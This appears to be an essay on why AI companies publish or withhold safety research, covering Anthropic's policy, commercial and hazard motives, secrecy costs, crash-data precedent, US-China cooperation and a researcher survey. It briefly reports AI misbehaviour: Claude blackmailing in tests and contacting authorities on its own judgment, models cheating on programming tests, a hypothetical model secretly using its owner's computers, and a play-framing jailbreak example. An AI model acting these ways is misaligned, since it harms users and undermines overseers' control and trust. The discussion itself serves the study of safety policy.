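Anthropic's founders have described its publication policy in slightly different ways. Daniela Amodei, its president, said on a podcast that the company publishes its safety research. Nick Joseph said it gives as much detail as it can so that other companies can reproduce the work. Chris Olah said that Anthropic didn't want to hoard safety knowledge, but that it weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Under Olah's version, Anthropic could withhold safety research that would also do a lot to advance capabilities.

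Staff accounts are closer to Olah's. In late 2023 a prominent member of the technical staff said Anthropic would publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, but didn't publish everything. In 2025 a senior researcher said people were generally very free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

One outside critic was surprised that Anthropic had made no firm commitment to publish, and counted only about five safety papers in a year from what the critic called a huge safety team. Others suggested that good papers take time. Another explanation was that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to clear work that was probably harmless but not obviously so. A paper that waits a year for a reviewer is as unavailable as an embargoed one, even though nobody decided to withhold it. The person who offered this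 explanation gave a 17% chance that, four years later, it would look obvious that Anthropic had avoided publishing alignment research in order to win the race. The count of five papers is out of date, since by 2026 Anthropic was releasing interpretability tools along with their code.

Openness has also brought Anthropic bad press. In 2025 it reported that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and sometimes contacted the authorities when it judged that a user was doing something seriously wrong. Many hostile news stories followed. One reader thought the press was punishing Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research openly. Another thought Anthropic had advertised Claude's reports to the authorities as a desirable feature, though its own document had described them as one of the "concerning extremes" of the model's behaviour. Whoever was right, a company that ran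 the same tests and stayed silent would have avoided the stories, which gives other companies a reason to withhold even findings that have no spillover.

### Which agendas companies hold back

The reports cover some kinds of work much better than others. The motives in this table are partly inferences from what the sources described.

| Kind of work | Who reported it | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
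| Generative AI methods that rivals could use | DeepMind researchers | Commercial |
| Results that make a company's own model look bad | Former DeepMind researchers | Reputation |
| Weaknesses in a rival's models | Former DeepMind researchers | Unclear |
| Measures against everyday misuse | Current and former OpenAI staff | Little reward for writing papers |
| Problems without solutions | A former OpenAI policy researcher | Probably reputation |
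| Scalable oversight | Outsiders, as a guess | Spillover |
| Defences against jailbreaks | Outsiders, as a guess | Protecting the company's own product |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | OpenAI and Anthropic | Hazard, with government involvement |

The most direct argument that spillover leads to secrecy concerns scalable oversight. One commentator argued in 2025 that scalable oversight made up a large percentage of the safety research at AI companies and was so useful for capabilities that the companies probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. The critic who had counted Anthropic's papers also had the impression that the company was keeping its oversight work private.

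The argument for spillover is strong because a company with a reliable way to judge legal arguments or research plans could train models on them, much as DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics.

The evidence that companies withhold this work is much weaker, because both people inferred it from outside the companies. Neither named an unpublished result, and no insider seems to have confirmed the claim. Oversight benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities, but that doesn't show what any company decided to publish.

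RLHF has been public since 2017, so the remaining question is whether companies withhold improvements to it. The clearest case of a company withholding this general kind of method is OpenAI, which chose not to explain how it trained o1. A participant in the discussion about OpenAI plausibly suggested that a company that learned how to stop its models from cheating on programming tests might not tell its competitors, since the method would give it a commercial advantage. Goodfire has published its probes for detecting that kind of cheating, but publication helps advertise the tools it sells.

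None of these insiders described a company blocking an interpretability paper, and interpretability is the agenda that companies most visibly continue to publish. However, the participant who described Anthropic's shortage of reviewers was more sympathetic to the company's caution because some of its earlier interpretability work had helped others improve capabilities.

Jailbreak papers pose a different problem, because even a paper on defending a model may help people attack it, and a paper that lists successful attacks gives them methods to copy. One commentator pointed out that even a title could be dangerous, for example if it revealed that telling a model it was writing a play defeated every safeguard. Elicitation papers can be dangerous in the same way when they explain how to make a model reveal something hazardous.

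### Commercial and hazard motives

Another participant in that discussion, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that a handful of reasons explained more than 80% of the decisions not to publish safety work:

- The work improves capabilities or makes models more obedient to everyone, including bad users, so the company doesn't want competitors to have it.
- The work contains the very material that the company is trying to stop models from producing.
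- Most people wouldn't regard the work as safety research, and describing it would be embarrassing.
- The company expects critics to find the work poor.
- The work is sound, but making it presentable takes too long.

The reasons for not publishing that company staff have confirmed most directly are the time a paper takes to write and the lack of any reward for writing one. People at Anthropic and OpenAI described these reasons as normal. Such reasons can keep work from any research agenda unpublished, whatever its spillover.

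The DeepMind reports suggest that deliberate restrictions are motivated more by commercial interest than by safety. A result that makes Gemini look worse than a competitor isn't hazardous. The embargo's fixed length also fits a commercial motive better, because a company's lead shrinks with time, while a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later. A short delay can reduce a hazard if defenders use it to prepare, as OpenAI and Anthropic hoped with cryptography, but none of the researchers described DeepMind's embargo as serving that purpose.

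Whom a company tells privately also suggests why it restricts a result. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke privately with the US government about cryptography and issued a joint statement, which fits a fear of misuse, since a company protecting a commercial lead would tell its rivals last. A company that withheld a result for safety reasons, because it feared spillover, would also avoid using that result to build stronger models. The current OpenAI researcher described nearly the opposite, a company that encouraged safety work that also improved capabilities and was generally puzzled by the idea that it might be better if the work did not.

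A company's decision to withhold work because of spillover can therefore be purely commercial. Anthropic is the main company whose staff have described spillover as harmful to the world, and even in its case outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how it weighs that harm.

The commercial motive also has limits. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, so a company can gain by keeping the technique for that secret. They have less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of the model causing a global catastrophe, because everyone else on Earth would share that benefit. A company would therefore gain little from monopolising research that helps only with catastrophic risk. But some warning signs of catastrophic risk are also problems for customers. For example, a model that secretly uses its owner's computers for its own purposes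 wastes the customer's money. Among research on catastrophic risk, companies have the strongest commercial reason to hoard work on these shared problems.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding safety research for commercial gain, sometimes called safety hoarding, makes different teams do the same work. Suppose three companies each need ten researcher-years to develop a way of catching deceptive models. If they all work in secret, they spend 30 in total. If the first company publishes before the others begin, and each of the others needs two researcher-years to adapt the method, the total is 14, which leaves 16 for other problems. This slightly overstates the saving, because repeating an experiment in a different setting can confirm the result or reveal a mistake. A university group that repeats a company's secret work also makes it public, which helps every developer.

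The other main harm from secrecy is that rival developers keep building stronger models without the safety method. Withholding the method could help only if regulators stopped everyone who lacked it from releasing models, so that the safest company was the only one able to operate. Without such a rule, rivals release their models anyway, and the world is safer if they all have the method, even if some choose not to use it.

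A company might also delay publishing a safety result until the public cares more about the subject, so that the announcement gets more attention. This would be risky because another group might publish first and a reputation for safety takes years to build. Outsiders lose from the delay even if the company eventually publishes everything.

Private circulation could reduce these losses without full publication. Lawyers and press officers might agree to share a worrying result with rival companies when they wouldn't agree to release it to newspapers. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement among its members for sharing such information. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it. Some industry bodies have real power, but others mainly provide publicity. Such a channel would also leave out universities and small non-profit groups.

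Work with large capabilities spillover is the hardest to share. A trusted intermediary could perhaps decide which details of a scalable oversight method are safe to pass on, but the details that make the method useful for supervising models may also make it useful for training them.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

Car companies provide a precedent. In 2025 Sandhaus and colleagues investigated why makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data. They found that the companies regarded their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, a barrier that earlier research had missed. A crash can reveal a situation that the software handles badly, and a company that has already learned from it has little desire to teach its competitors.

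The parallel with AI isn't exact. People who buy or ride in a car already care whether it will crash, while the idea of losing control of an AI system is less familiar. Cars also do one job, which makes them easier to regulate. A company must show some evidence of safety before it can put a self-driving car on the road, so it needs safety research to sell the car at all. AI companies can mostly release a more capable model without showing that much evidence.

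Those differences suggest that AI companies may withhold more safety research as customers and regulators begin to demand evidence of safety. If companies needed a reliable monitor to sell a model, the monitor would be as commercially valuable as a training method. Regulators could limit this by requiring companies to share safety data as well as produce it.

Crash data also resembles findings about a closed AI model in that outsiders can't easily rediscover it. To learn that a rival's car misjudged a reflection on a wet road, an engineer would need the rival's records or have to wait for a similar accident.

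### Sharing safety research with a rival state

Governments worry about who reads safety research as well as what it contains. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how risky it would be for countries such as the United States and China to work together on four kinds of safety research. Such cooperation has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

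The four areas are:

- Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing a company used to train a model.
- Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, for example for reporting accidents.
- Infrastructure is the software and computing facilities that safety researchers use.
- Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area on whether cooperation might advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the country sharing the work, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Their ratings are below.

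| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

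They concluded that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols, and harder, though not impossible, on infrastructure and evaluations. Scoring minimal as 0, minimal to moderate as 1 and moderate as 2 gives protocols 0, verification 2, evaluations 5 and infrastructure 6. This scoring weights all four risks equally, which a government might not do.

Protocols score well because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For verification, the main worries are that inspectors might learn about a country's chips or security, and that a rival might hide a flaw in the system that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find faults, so publication reduces the risk here.

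Infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. Computers set aside for safety experiments can also train a model for use as a weapon. Evaluation software is less of a concern, and Inspect, the UK government's testing software, probably reveals nothing sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues thought sharing elicitation techniques, which fall under evaluations, could be particularly sensitive because a rival can apply them directly to its own models. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which later became part of the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. But they rated the effect on worldwide capabilities as minimal to moderate, because so many people already work on making models better. Evaluations in biology, chemistry or hacking may also contain dangerous knowledge in the test questions themselves, unlike tests for false or biased statements.

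None of the four areas scored above minimal to moderate for advancing capabilities, and the moderate ratings all concern sensitive information or opportunities for harm. The case for restricting these areas therefore rests more on misuse and national secrets than on spillover. Bucknall and colleagues don't rate most of the work in which spillover is the main worry. They mention RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, but they don't rate it or interpretability.

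The ratings also apply to cooperation, which is riskier than publication in one respect. A country that runs joint tests may have to give its partner access to models and computers, which publishing a paper does not require. The other three risks apply at least as strongly to open publication, because the rival can read the paper too. Without the last column, infrastructure and evaluations tie at 4, verification scores 1 and protocols score 0.

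Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of cooperation in each area to future research. Their ratings are therefore evidence about the risks of sharing, but not about how much safety a country would lose by refusing to share. Evaluations may be the riskiest of the four areas to withhold as well as one of the riskiest to share, since two governments that test models differently may disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability.

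Researchers already cooperate much more than governments do. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so a ban on joint work would affect only a minority of them, while a ban on publication would cut Chinese readers off from all of them.

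### Laws that affect publication

Academics who work with colleagues in a rival country usually have to follow national guidance. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this involves considering whether somebody could misuse the research and whether their partners have military links or appear on sanctions lists. American researchers may also have to consult the Commerce Control List, which lists goods and technologies subject to export controls, including some encryption software. Companies face further checks when foreign investors buy into them. Few of these rules take account of how a particular technology works, so they offer little help in deciding whether an interpretability method is more sensitive than a test for bias.

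Export controls affect private sharing more than open publication. American rules have long excluded public information and fundamental research, which is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. If a university team posts a new method online, a reader in Beijing can generally use it without anyone applying for a licence. A company that keeps a method secret may need a licence to send it to a researcher in Beijing if the method falls within the controls. Showing it to a foreign colleague in California can also count as an export.

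The exemption therefore works against the compromise that many alignment researchers favour, in which a small trusted group shares sensitive results across borders, because a result loses the exemption when its authors agree to keep it confidential. Most alignment research is probably not on any control list, so the problem is small at present. It could grow if governments began to list methods for training or testing advanced models. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safeguards that seem sufficient for an obscure subject may become inadequate once people see its importance for national security, as happened with nuclear research.

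Officials can also limit what outsiders learn without a rule about publication. The US government did so in 2026 with the pause in cryptography research and the order cutting off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though neither measure targeted alignment research.

Some people want much broader legal limits. Nate Soares wanted a closed network for interpretability in 2023, and he and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have since argued that publishing research into more powerful AI techniques should be illegal. Such a law would cover alignment work with large spillover unless it made an exception. With an exception, officials would have to decide which papers were really about safety, and capabilities researchers would have a reason to present their work as alignment. Ren and colleagues say some already do this to look responsible.

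### What alignment researchers think

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally disagreed that people should not do alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

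More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they weren't indifferent to its pace. AE Studio's explanation is that they thought capabilities were advancing so quickly that alignment research would add little to them. Guest and colleagues take the same view of accidental insights. But the statement about alignment research was also very strict. Almost any useful result has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could reject the statement and still want to withhold the few papers with large spillover. The statement also didn't mention publication, and someone might think a project worth doing but prefer to share the results only with colleagues.

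AE Studio recruited almost all of its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and a related forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR, and 18% of respondents were helping to lead an alignment organisation. It probably underrepresented academics who don't read those forums, and these academics may be even less worried about spillover. The survey is from 2024, before companies used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models such as o1 and R1.

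The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work. They predicted this ranking accurately when asked what their colleagues thought. But they expected other alignment researchers to see progress on capabilities and alignment as incompatible, and most did not.

A junior researcher who wrongly believes that the whole field disapproves of risky work may leave a useful result unpublished, or choose a safer project, without asking anyone. Nobody has imposed a restriction in such cases, and former employees won't tell reporters about the missing papers.
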